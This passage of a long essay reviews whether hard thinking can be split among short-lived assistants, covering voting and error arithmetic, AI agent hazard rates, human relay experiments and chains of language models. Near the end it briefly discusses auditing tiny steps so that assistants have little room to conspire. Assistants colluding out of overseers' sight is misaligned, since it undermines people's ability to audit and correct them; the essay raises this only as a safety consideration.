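In more recent data, the growth of teams is clearer than the narrowing of individual researchers. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) studied about 48,000 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37% and papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics, while the range of established researchers' earlier work hardly changed. The study found no clear break in these trends after generative AI spread in 2022.

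Dividing the work may also have a drawback. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) compared 3 million scientists by how readily they moved into new fields. Those who moved most were more likely to write highly disruptive papers, meaning papers that later work cites in place of the papers before them. Late in their careers, they did so about as often as specialists did early on. But they published fewer papers, and such scientists have become rarer. *Specialisation and the Career Outcomes of Inventors* (2026) likewise links specialization to a lower chance of contributing to a top-cited invention later. These are correlations, and people who choose to specialize may differ in other ways.

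### Insight as search

So far, we have assumed that every spare minute produces a minute's worth of progress. This suits routine work, but a hard problem may depend on an idea that most assistants miss. Suppose each assistant finds the idea with probability p, independently of the others, and the next assistant can check it within one step's budget. The chain then needs 1/p steps on average to find the idea. If p is 1/100, the average is 100 steps, and about 300 steps give a 95% chance of finding it.

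Messages help most when a problem needs several ideas in a row. If a problem needs three ideas and each assistant has a 1/100 chance of finding the next one, a chain that passes on every confirmed idea needs about 300 steps. If one assistant had to find all three in a single turn, it would take about a million attempts.

The assistants have to try different things, though, which requires some randomness, a clock or a record of what has failed. Checking also has to be very reliable when correct ideas are rare. If one idea in 10,000 is correct and the checkers wrongly accept 1% of the others, about 99% of the accepted ideas are wrong.

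If an idea's prerequisites take longer to learn than the step budget allows, p may be zero, and then no number of steps is enough. Yudkowsky claims this about his one-day agents. Strictly speaking, an assistant typing letters at random could produce any text, but a particular sentence of 100 letters would take about 10<sup>141</sup> attempts, and the next assistant would still have to recognise that it was right. Christiano hopes people can split the prerequisites so that each piece of the idea has a reasonable chance of being found within one turn.

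The chains in the PSPACE proofs avoid these problems because someone outside the chain supplies the algorithm. Each assistant only follows a rule, so catching up takes the same amount of work at every step and no assistant needs to have an idea. To produce an invention such as Hessian-free optimization this way, the algorithm's author would have to know a good way to find the method or settle for having the chain try every possible text. The chain could search for a good algorithm itself, but there are about 10<sup>60</sup> programs of 200 bits.

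### Mistakes and votes

A long chain also has many chances to go wrong. Suppose the final answer is right only if every step is right, and each step is right with probability q, independently of the others. A chain of T steps then succeeds with probability q<sup>T</sup>. With q = 0.999, this is 37% for 1,000 steps and about 0.005% for 10,000. To have an even chance of completing a million steps correctly, the assistants could average at most about seven mistakes per ten million steps.

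Voting can reduce the error rate. Let ε = 1 − q, and have three assistants do each step independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

For ε = 0.001, this is about three in a million. With five voters, at least three have to be wrong, so the error rate falls to about one in a hundred million.

For any odd number of voters n, there are 2<sup>n−1</sup> combinations of right and wrong votes with a wrong majority. If ε is below one half, each has a probability of at most (ε(1 − ε))<sup>n/2</sup>. The majority is therefore wrong with probability at most

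½ (4ε(1 − ε))<sup>n/2</sup>

The chance that the majority is wrong shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the number of voters per step only has to grow like the logarithm of the chain's length. Even if assistants are wrong 10% of the time, 37 votes per step give a chain of a million steps at least a 99% chance of success. The million-step experiment in a later section relies on this kind of voting.

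In a serial chain, assistants can vote on the same step one after another. Each ignores the earlier votes, works from the last agreed result and adds its vote to a tally in the message. The votes have to be easy to compare, so this works for moves in a puzzle but not for notes, since two good sets can be worded differently. Voting is also a poor way to find rare ideas. If only one assistant in a hundred has the right idea, the other 99 outvote it, so the chain has to check the ideas instead of counting votes.

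The arithmetic changes if assistants make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, describe this with a correlation ρ. With probability ρ, all the voters act as one, and otherwise they vote independently. If e<sub>n</sub> is the error rate of n independent voters, the error rate becomes

ρε + (1 − ρ)e<sub>n</sub>

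Extra voters can remove the second term but not the first. The table shows the chance that the whole chain succeeds when ε = 0.001:

| Votes per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 0.005% | almost none |
| Three, independent | 99.7% | 97% | 5% |
| Five, independent | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |
| Five, with ρ = 0.1 | 90% | 37% | almost none |

With ρ = 0.1, even a thousand voters would do no better than the last row.

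Some shared mistakes are worse than this, because voting makes the wrong answer more likely. Suppose one step in a thousand contains a trap that catches 60% of assistants. Such traps give each assistant an average error rate of only 0.06%, but at a step with a trap, a majority of 101 independent voters chooses the wrong answer about 98% of the time. Repeating the vote doesn't help. The chain needs assistants who make different mistakes, or a check that doesn't depend on their opinion.

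### What each handover loses

Messages can also lose information when nobody makes a mistake in the work itself. Liu and colleagues consider a yes-or-no answer that assistants pass along without adding evidence. They measure its quality by the bias μ, which is twice the chance of being right minus one, so a coin toss has a bias of 0 and a certain answer 1. Each handover multiplies the bias by a fidelity γ, and after L handovers

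μ<sub>L</sub> = γ<sup>L</sup> μ<sub>0</sub>

The miscopied bit in the section on lost information decays in this way, with γ = 0.98 for an error rate of 1%. When the assistants hand over a numerical estimate, each handover adds the same amount to its average squared error.

Liu and colleagues note that chains can still improve an answer when each assistant adds evidence, for example by using a tool or checking a source. The model from the start of this section shows how loss and new work balance. Suppose that each message leaves out a fraction λ of the earlier work. Progress stops when an assistant's new work only replaces what the message leaves out, at

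k = (B − w)/(r + λ)

In the ten-minute example, losing 5% at each handover lowers the ceiling from 80 minutes to 53, so forgetting limits the total in the same way catching up does. A re-readable record would prevent the loss, but each assistant would still need time to catch up.

Voting can compensate for lossy messages, within limits. Liu and colleagues analyse trees in which groups of assistants vote and pass the result up to the next group. When a weak signal goes through one layer of three-way votes, its bias changes by a factor of

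γ(1.5 − 0.5ρ)

If this is more than 1, the tree turns many weak answers into a strong one. Otherwise, a deep enough tree ends up no better than guessing. With γ = 0.8, voting wins only if ρ is below 0.5. The simulations used to test these predictions were built on the same assumptions, so they don't show how much real assistants lose at a handover.

### Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate

The formula q<sup>T</sup> has a close relative in research on AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared agents' success on software tasks with the time people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that they are equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time. If h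 is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2<sup>−t/h</sup>

The horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. At an 80% success rate, an agent can manage tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and at 99%, about one-seventieth as long. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

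On this account, dividing a task among several assistants helps if the chain can check each part and repeat the ones that fail. Division alone doesn't help, because the parts' chances of success multiply to the chance for the whole task. A task of eight half-lives has a 1 in 256 chance of success in one attempt. If the chain divides it into eight parts of one half-life each and reliably checks each part, the task takes 16 turns on average.

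METR's own results don't fit a constant hazard exactly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, instead of about three times. By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. He now favoured the formula

2<sup>−(t/h)<sup>κ</sup></sup>

where κ = 1 gives the old account and a smaller κ means that the hazard falls during a task. A reanalysis of METR's data put κ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With κ = 0.6, an agent completes 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, instead of 6%, but only 84% of tasks a tenth as long, instead of 93%. Ord considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain, because two formulas that fit the data about equally well differ on it by a factor of 20.

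However, success rates can follow this pattern even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose that half the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. Most early failures come from the tasks with the shorter half-life, so success drops quickly at first and then slowly, although each task's hazard is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't rule out constant hazards within tasks, or even rising ones.

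Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed about as often as one run of a 60-minute task, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. In METR's data, for the agents with the longest horizons, two runs typically both succeeded about as often as one run of a task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, depending on the data release. These agents were therefore less likely to succeed at a task twice as long than to succeed twice at the original task, which suggests a rising hazard.

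Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard is less firm. It is strongest for five leading models in the first release. In the second release, it depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. It also depends on the assumption that repeated runs don't share hidden causes of failure.

A rising hazard could mean that an agent's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. In that case, a fresh assistant with a clean summary might do better than one that carries on. Longer tasks may instead be harder for AI in a way that human working time doesn't measure, and a fresh assistant would face the same difficulty. Zhao concludes that separating these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths.

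## Experiments with people working in relay

The model in the previous section used invented numbers. Experiments with people provide some real ones, although from much shorter chains. In one experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns on the same problem. Researchers who study how culture changes have run others since the 1930s, passing stories, tools and puzzles along chains of people.

### Relay programming

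In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, who later worked with Christiano on amplification, proposed turning the idea into a game called relay programming. The first player receives an email containing a programming problem and has ten minutes to write an email to the second player. The game continues with new players until someone solves the problem. Only the email passes between players, so this is a chain in the strict sense.

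Shlegeris's example came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The task was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. Shlegeris didn't know how to solve it and doubted that ten minutes would get him far, but thought he had a 75% chance of solving it in five hours. He imagined players keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first might name three approaches, the next three might each investigate one and summarise it, and a fifth might read the summaries and choose an approach. Some players could use their turn to condense old notes.

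He wanted to know how much the short turns would slow the work, and how the slowdown would depend on the length of the turns. For some programming jobs, where the next step is usually obvious, he expected the work to take less than twice as long. He thought that translating a complicated sentence into idiomatic French, without translation tools, was probably impossible in ten-minute turns. He also thought this an unfair test, because the translation would take him a long time even without the limit.

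Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor in place of the email. A typical easy problem asked how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, which is about 290 turns, and a minority of the players did much of the work. Four of the chains show how differently the relay could go:

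| Problem | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Good progress, but no answer |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Answer wrong by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | No answer, because of an error in one line of code |

Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. At 90 minutes each, 48 hours would be enough for 32 problems, eight times as many as the relay solved. This comparison is rough because Ought didn't have anyone solve the problems alone under the same conditions, and it concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient. The average problem also received only about 72 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 had no more than five players, so some may have gone unsolved only because nobody continued them.

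That excuse doesn't apply to the chain of 41, which worked for almost seven hours. Its program kept a record of which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The error survived until the last player. Finding it required understanding both the problem and a fairly large program, and ten minutes was too short for that, so the later players kept building on a program that could not give the right answer.

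### A ten-page document or a clear next step

One participant later described turns in which the player spent all ten minutes reading. The player would open a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and would have no time left even to rephrase it. In the simple model, catching up had used the whole step budget, so the per-step contribution was zero.

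The same player made most progress when a predecessor had left a definite task. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Christiano hoped for this kind of division, although writing the test took some judgement, so the player was not quite a human transistor. However, an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that the test was needed. Some work, such as finding a bug, didn't divide in this way.

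Players invented ways to reduce how much they had to read. They labelled notes in square brackets and crossed out dead ends so that others could see what to skip. In the problem Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, players used several turns to tidy the notes and write down next steps. Players of at least one problem also wrote out a strategy of setting some turns aside for this work. Ought didn't test whether these editing turns save more time than they take.

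Catching up could take a whole turn in the relay, but how often it did is unknown because Ought didn't time the reading. Ought also didn't limit the length of the notes, which may have made the problem worse. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said the project settled little about the larger question, since the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Ought ended the relay and in 2019 turned to experiments in which people divided tasks into trees.

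### Planes and towers

Controlled experiments use simpler tasks with a score anyone can measure. In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2008), Caldwell and Millen asked people to make a paper plane to fly as far as possible, or to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Ten chains of ten people did each task. Each person watched others for five minutes and then built for five.

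The first planes flew an average of 2.3 metres and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. The towers grew from 34 to 53 centimetres, but heights varied so much that the difference between first and last was barely statistically significant. A test of the trend across all ten positions gave clearer evidence of improvement in both tasks. Later planes from different chains looked more alike than early ones, which suggests that the chains were finding some of the same good designs.

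These were not strict chains, because builders overlapped and could talk, and all earlier planes and towers stayed on display with their scores. A new person joined every two and a half minutes. The experiment also fixed the catch-up time at half of each turn, so it can't show whether later people needed longer to catch up. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* adds that most people have made paper planes before and can copy one by following its folds. A half-finished proof is much harder to copy from its appearance.

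In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) gave the same kind of task to 80 children aged four to six, who built towers from plasticine and sticks in chains of ten. The children saw earlier constructions, but their chains did not accumulate improvements as the adults' had. Whether a chain makes progress therefore depends on what its members can do with what they receive, as Yudkowsky argued about his one-day agents.

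### How long people take to catch up

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, directly measured how much work it takes to catch up with earlier progress. Students played a computer game in which they combined six basic resources to discover tools, then used the tools to make parts for a totem pole. In 53 chains of four students, each student played for 25 minutes. The game gave each student a record of every recipe the chain had found. The tools did not carry over, so the student had to make them again before going further. Another 53 students each played four sessions on separate days, keeping their own records from one session to the next.

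Scores rose along the chains, but students who played alone scored an average of 285 points higher after 100 minutes of total work. The best totem poles in the game were worth over 7,000 points. In the last session, the lone students spent 3.2 minutes remaking their old tools, which left 87% of the time for new work. The fourth student in a chain spent 8.7 minutes remaking tools and had 65% left. The lone students had more tools to remake, but practice had made them faster.

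In the chains, catching up took about 20% of the second student's session and 35% of the fourth's, rising by about 1.6 minutes from one student to the next. At that rate, the fourteenth student would have no time for new work. The simple model predicts that the increases would shrink as catch-up time neared the full session, because each student adds less than the one before. Chains of four are too short to show which is right, or whether people would find a way around the problem. *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving*, an earlier experiment with a tool-discovery game, also found that people who inherited more tools took longer to recreate them, although they still ended their 25 minutes with more tools than their predecessors.

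The record also listed only successful recipes, so a student could waste time on a combination that had already failed for a predecessor. By the fourth position, only 39% of the combinations that students tried were new to the chain, although remaking inherited tools accounts for some of the repetition.

The one advantage of short turns was that students tired less. A third set of students, who played for 50 minutes without a break, slowed from about 210 combinations in the first half to 176 in the second. A chain of two students playing 25 minutes each scored about as well as one of these students. Students who worked alone and returned on another day scored higher than both.

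Derex and colleagues doubt that equal total time is a fair comparison, because the lone student gets four times as much practice as anyone in the chain. Comparing them this way is a fair measure of efficiency, but Christiano never claimed that chains are efficient. His 100,000 scientists had 1,900 years to match one year of work, so he could accept losing a third of every turn. The threat to his position is that the loss might keep growing until it takes up the whole turn.

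### Written messages between players

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest controlled experiment to a chain of assistants. Ten chains of eight people played ten unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives per game and then wrote a message to the next player, who saw nothing else of the earlier play. The message box already contained the message the writer had received, so keeping old advice took no effort. Players earned a bonus if their successor did well.

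The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later position in the chain added about 1.5 more. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Additions made up about 80% of the editing, and players who did well changed the message more than those who did badly. This protected the chains from weak players. Sometimes a player finished a whole game and the next failed the first level, but the message often survived and the following player could finish the game again.

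Tessler and colleagues compared these chains with people from a separate experiment who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average lone player after roughly the same number of lives. Games that took lone players longer to learn also took chains longer.

The video game result looks much better for chains than the totem result, but the two experiments limited different things. The video games limited lives, and a player could read the message for as long as necessary without losing one. The result therefore shows that a few sentences can replace much of what a person learns from failed attempts, but it doesn't show how much time the handover takes. The totem game limited time, and a written recipe didn't give its reader the speed that comes from practice.

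The comparison is also weakened because chain players started each game from the first level, while lone players resumed at the level they had reached. With games of four to six levels and only eight players, the experiment can't show whether a message would eventually become too long to use. It also doesn't show how short the messages could have been, because they had no length limit.

### Good methods that chains lose

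A chain can also pass on a worse method because it is easier to learn. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied this in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), with 3,450 people in 20 populations over 12 generations. Each person saw six pictures with a hidden order. They could pick any two, and the program swapped the pair if it was in the wrong order. Fewer comparisons earned a higher score.

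Most people with a recognisable method used one of two well-known algorithms. Selection sort compares the first picture with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons in the same sequence. Gnome sort compares neighbours and moves a misplaced picture back one place at a time until no more swaps are needed, then returns to where it left off. It can finish in five comparisons, but it is harder to explain and follow because the next comparison always depends on the last result.

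Of the 150 people who started without any predecessors, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. In half of the populations, later participants could see the previous generation's scores when choosing whom to learn from, and in the other half they could not. By the last four generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations without scores, and gnome sort dominated eight of the ten with scores.

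Gnome sort was hard to pass on. About 65% of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. If a strict chain had a 35% chance of passing on a method at each handover, the method would survive three handovers only about 4% of the time, unless someone rediscovered it. The populations with visible scores kept gnome sort because each generation had 15 people, and the next generation could copy those who had succeeded.

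Thompson and colleagues also gave some people 52 attempts each, as many as four generations would have. These people did better than the populations without scores but worse than the populations with scores. A chain of assistants could get a similar benefit by having several assistants attempt each step and passing on only the best result. This takes more labour and requires a reliable score. The experiment doesn't show how well a single chain would do, because each participant could learn from up to three people. It also doesn't isolate the effect of written messages, because participants saw demonstrations too. A follow-up experiment found that the demonstrations did more than the written descriptions to pass on complex methods.

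Other experiments suggest that a single line of transmission is fragile. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, describes an experiment with difficult tasks such as tying complex knots. Groups of five people who could each learn from five predecessors improved much more than chains in which one person learned from one, though the groups also had five times as many people working. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, researchers placed an algorithm in chains of people solving a planning problem. The algorithm did not share a common human bias in exploring the options. Its solutions helped the people soon after it in the chain, but the improvement faded in later generations. People also seemed to copy the algorithm less often than they copied equally successful humans.

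Mathematical models had predicted this kind of drift, according to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), which adapts the video-game experiment for language models. In these models, people who see only their predecessor's output gradually replace the evidence with what they already expected. An assistant with an unusual idea may therefore have to pass on evidence that the idea works as well as the result.

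### Progress without understanding

Chains of people can improve a design that none of them understands. In an experiment in Lille, students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each had five tries. The next student in the chain received only the last two settings and their speeds.

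The average speed rose from 124 metres per hour at the end of the first student's turn to 146 at the end of the fifth's. The fastest possible speed was about 154. The students also took a test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The average score was about 4.5 out of 10 for both the first and last students in the chain, so they had made most of the possible improvement without learning more about what made a wheel faster.

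The messages were tiny, since two of the 20,736 possible settings take less than 30 bits and their speeds take a few more. Such short messages were enough because each student could test a change and see at once whether it helped. A student who received the best setting so far could start from there, with almost nothing to catch up on.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters. This made little difference to the wheel's speed, which depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both properties. Students who inherited a theory about one property understood that property better and the other worse, and they tried a narrower range of wheels. Longer messages can therefore do harm if they lead the next person to stop looking elsewhere.

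The wheel experiment supports Christiano's belief that people with little time can make progress together, but not his hope that they can do so with understanding. The wheel also had only four settings, and every try gave a clear score. Inventing Hessian-free optimization can't be reduced to a short list of settings, and most partial ideas for it can't be scored in a few minutes.

### What became of Christiano's forecast

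In 2018, in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano described what the demonstrations he expected within one to two years might look like. He expected more than small improvements to a design, but he didn't expect anyone to carry out a whole hard task, such as designing Hessian-free optimization, in tiny pieces. Machine learning might automate many of the pieces, but for hard tasks this would have to wait for better models. Alternatively, people could do some of the reasoning in the ordinary way and break down a part in detail only when someone challenged it.

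Ought's relay, later that year, did not fairly test this forecast. Christiano had assumed moderate training and experience, but most of Ought's volunteers worked on only a few problems. They also had to finish the whole task in short turns, which is harder than breaking down only the parts that someone challenges.

Two years later, Christiano acknowledged that the demonstrations had not appeared. He added that enough progress on some easier physics questions would have met the spirit of his forecast. He invited the reader who had asked to check again after another year, and to treat it as further evidence if even these easy cases didn't look much better.

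The missed deadline is weak evidence against his view of how far thinking can be divided, since he blamed the delay mostly on the difficulty of organising people and getting things done. But his side of the dispute still lacks the evidence he had promised. The laboratory chains don't supply it, because a single person can make good progress on their tasks within a couple of hours. None of them tests whether people with short turns can together reach an idea that takes one person months to learn.

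## Experiments with language models working in relay

Ought's longest relay with people had 41 turns. Researchers have since run chains of language models with more than a million steps, and they can control exactly what each assistant reads and passes on. The results depend heavily on whether each assistant only has to apply a known rule, or has to continue a line of reasoning or find a new idea.

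### A million steps with a supplied rule

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start on the first of three pegs, stacked in order of size. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In 2025, leading models that wrote out all the moves in one go usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

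Each assistant in the chain made one move and was a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The prompt gave the rules, the current position of every disk, the previous move and a complete strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The assistant wrote down its move and the new positions for the next assistant.

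The message is the puzzle's configuration, as in the PSPACE proof. Twenty disks on three pegs have 3<sup>20</sup> possible arrangements, so 32 bits can specify any one of them, and one more bit records whether the last move involved the smallest disk. The models wrote this out as lists of numbers, but 33 bits would have been enough.

Several assistants answered each step independently until one answer led every other by three votes. A typical assistant made a mistake about once in a thousand steps, and at that rate this voting rule makes about one wrong decision in a billion. The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because models often produce such answers when their reasoning has gone wrong. The chain solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

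Step 10,241 was much harder than the others, for no obvious reason. It needed 18 votes because many assistants read one peg's list from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Voting still produced the right move, but the result would have been ruined if the assistants had shared a stronger tendency to err on a few steps.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to separate "execution" from "insight". They report that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, and they acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that unreliable assistants can reliably carry out a very long procedure they are given, but not that they can discover one.

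They also argue that tiny steps could make AI safer, since people can audit each one and the assistants have little opportunity to conspire. But Yudkowsky's 2018 objection still applies. An assistant that sees only one move can't tell whether the whole procedure serves a good purpose.

In a smaller experiment, the models had to find the steps themselves. Some proposed ways of splitting a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and this repeated for up to five levels. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. This arrangement is a tree. The models also probably knew methods for long multiplication from their training, so they didn't have to invent one.

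### Reasoning in turns of 8,000 tokens

Most hard problems don't come with a rule for the next step. Reasoning models work on them by writing out long trains of thought. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can continue its reasoning after losing most of what it has written. A process is "Markovian" if its next step depends only on its present state.

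Delethink first lets the model write up to 8,000 tokens about a question. If the model hasn't finished, the program clears the context and gives the model the question again, followed by the last 4,000 tokens it wrote. The model can then add up to 4,000 new tokens before the next reset. The program also keeps the first 100 tokens of the first turn, which may contain a plan. In this chain, the model can reread the question at every turn, passes on a message of about 4,000 tokens and has no clock. The program doesn't prompt the model to summarize its work, so a result from an early turn survives only if the model keeps repeating it.

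The researchers trained a small model, R1-Distill 1.5B, to work this way on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the training program makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Five turns gave the model 24,000 tokens in total. For comparison, they trained one copy that could see all of its reasoning up to 24,000 tokens, and another that had to stop at 8,000.

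The chained model scored higher than the ordinary 24,000-token model on three sets of competition problems from 2024 and 2025, and matched or slightly beat it on programming tasks and PhD-level science questions. The copy that stopped at 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 points lower than the chained model, so the later turns did improve the results.

The difference grew when the models could think for longer than in training. The ordinary models stopped improving at about their training limits, while the chained model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. It needed as many as 140,000 tokens, or about 34 turns, to solve some problems.

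In a further run, the limit during training was 96,000 tokens, or 23 turns. After only 150 more training steps on harder problems, the model solved 49% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using 36,000 tokens on average.

The method also saves computation when the reasoning is long. The model attends to everything in its context each time it generates a token, so doubling the length of the reasoning roughly quadruples the computation spent on attention in ordinary reasoning but only doubles it in the chain. For training with an average of 96,000 tokens per solution, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that ordinary reasoning would take 27 months on a single H100 processor and the chain would take seven. Below about 30,000 tokens, the chain needs slightly more computation because the model must process the carried-over text again after each reset.

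### How much the next turn needs

Models can work this way even without special training. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that three untrained R1-Distill models solved, either with up to 32,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning or in a chain:

| Model size | 2024, ordinary | 2024, chained | 2025, ordinary | 2025, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3 | 37.2 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
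| 7 billion | 54.4 | 64.1 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model shown only a short text at a time behaves as if it has plenty of room left, and so thinks for longer. Some of the gain may come from this extra thinking.

Extra length doesn't always help, however. In another test, the program added the word "Wait" whenever the smallest model was about to finish early. The model's earlier reasoning all stayed in its context. Its solutions grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell. In one example, it reached the right answer more than once before another "Wait" led it to a wrong one.

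Two larger untrained models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, needed longer turns. They recovered most of their ordinary performance with turns of 16,000 tokens but fell behind with 8,000. In a majority vote over repeated attempts at the science questions, GPT-OSS solved 161 in the chain and 159 with ordinary reasoning. Qwen3 solved 138 either way.

To find out how much the message between turns has to hold, the researchers kept each turn at 8,000 tokens and varied the message length from 1,000 to 7,000. With a 1,000-token message, a chain can write about 43,000 tokens in six turns. With a 7,000-token message, it needs 37 turns to write about as much, because each turn after the first has room for only 1,000 new tokens. The R1-Distill models were about equally accurate throughout this range, so shorter messages saved turns with little effect on accuracy.

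A short carryover did hurt in other cases:

- Qwen3 30B solved fewer mathematics and programming problems as its carryover shrank. It writes longer solutions to these than to the science questions, and its original training used much longer contexts.
- When turns were only 4,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model also did better with a longer carryover.
- With turns of 2,000 tokens and a carryover of 1,000, untrained models almost never finished within their total budget. Training raised the smallest model above its original level, but it remained worse than with longer turns.
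- On 14 × 14 crosswords, both larger models did worse in a chain than with ordinary reasoning, although they had done about as well on 7 × 7 ones.

The researchers chose crosswords to make the method fail, because the words already found must be carried through every reset. This is another example of the "wide" state from the 2018 discussion. A 14 × 14 grid has only 196 squares, so a compact copy would take up a small part of a carryover message of several thousand tokens, though the researchers suggest that the grid and its entries may not fit. The method probably failed because the untrained models didn't write such a copy before each reset, rather than because the message was too small.

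### Notes and stored files

The Delethink carryover is the last text the model wrote, but other systems require the model to write notes for the next call. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (Mitra and Ulukus, 2026) uses a series of fresh calls to GPT-5 mini. Each call can consult the question and the whole input, along with a summary, a page of working notes and any files that earlier calls stored. It can run code, and it must create or update at least one file. If it doesn't finish the task, it must name one concrete next action and explain why this could change or confirm the answer. Ought's players had made the most progress when they received a definite task of this kind.

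They compared the chain with a single call on four tests that use long inputs:

| Test | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, chain | Average calls in chain | Cost per task, one call and chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 87% | 92% | 1.8 | $0.11 and $0.21 |
| BABILong | 44% | 59% | 2.7 | $0.13 and $0.32 |
| LongBench v2 | 41% | 52% | 2.4 | $0.12 and $0.29 |
| OOLONG-real | 14% | 38% | 3.4 | $0.14 and $0.44 |

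The gain was smallest on RULER, where many tasks only require finding a passage, and largest on OOLONG-real, where the model has to collect and compare many small observations. The chain cost about two and a half times as much on average. Mitra and Ulukus give no results for a single-call system with the same budget, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

They also describe ways the notes can mislead. If the first call chooses a bad definition of the events to count, later calls may keep that definition, much as Ought's players kept building on a faulty line of code. A later call may also ignore a good file and start again from a worse position.

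A model can also choose when to write notes and what to forget. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained a family of models called StateLM to do this. StateLM reads part of a document, records the important facts in a notebook and deletes the original text from its context. It can search the document and read parts of it again later. The models first trained on examples from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, and some then trained further with reinforcement learning.

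The 14-billion-parameter StateLM, with a window of 32,000 tokens, correctly answered 84% of a set of questions about novels. Qwen3, the ordinary model it was made from, scored 78% with a window of 128,000 tokens. On questions about long chat histories, StateLM scored 64% and Qwen3 54%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a research test with an average input of 552,000 tokens, StateLM scored 51% and Qwen3 about 5%, both with windows of 128,000 tokens. Much of this last gap probably comes from StateLM's ability to search material that doesn't fit in the window.

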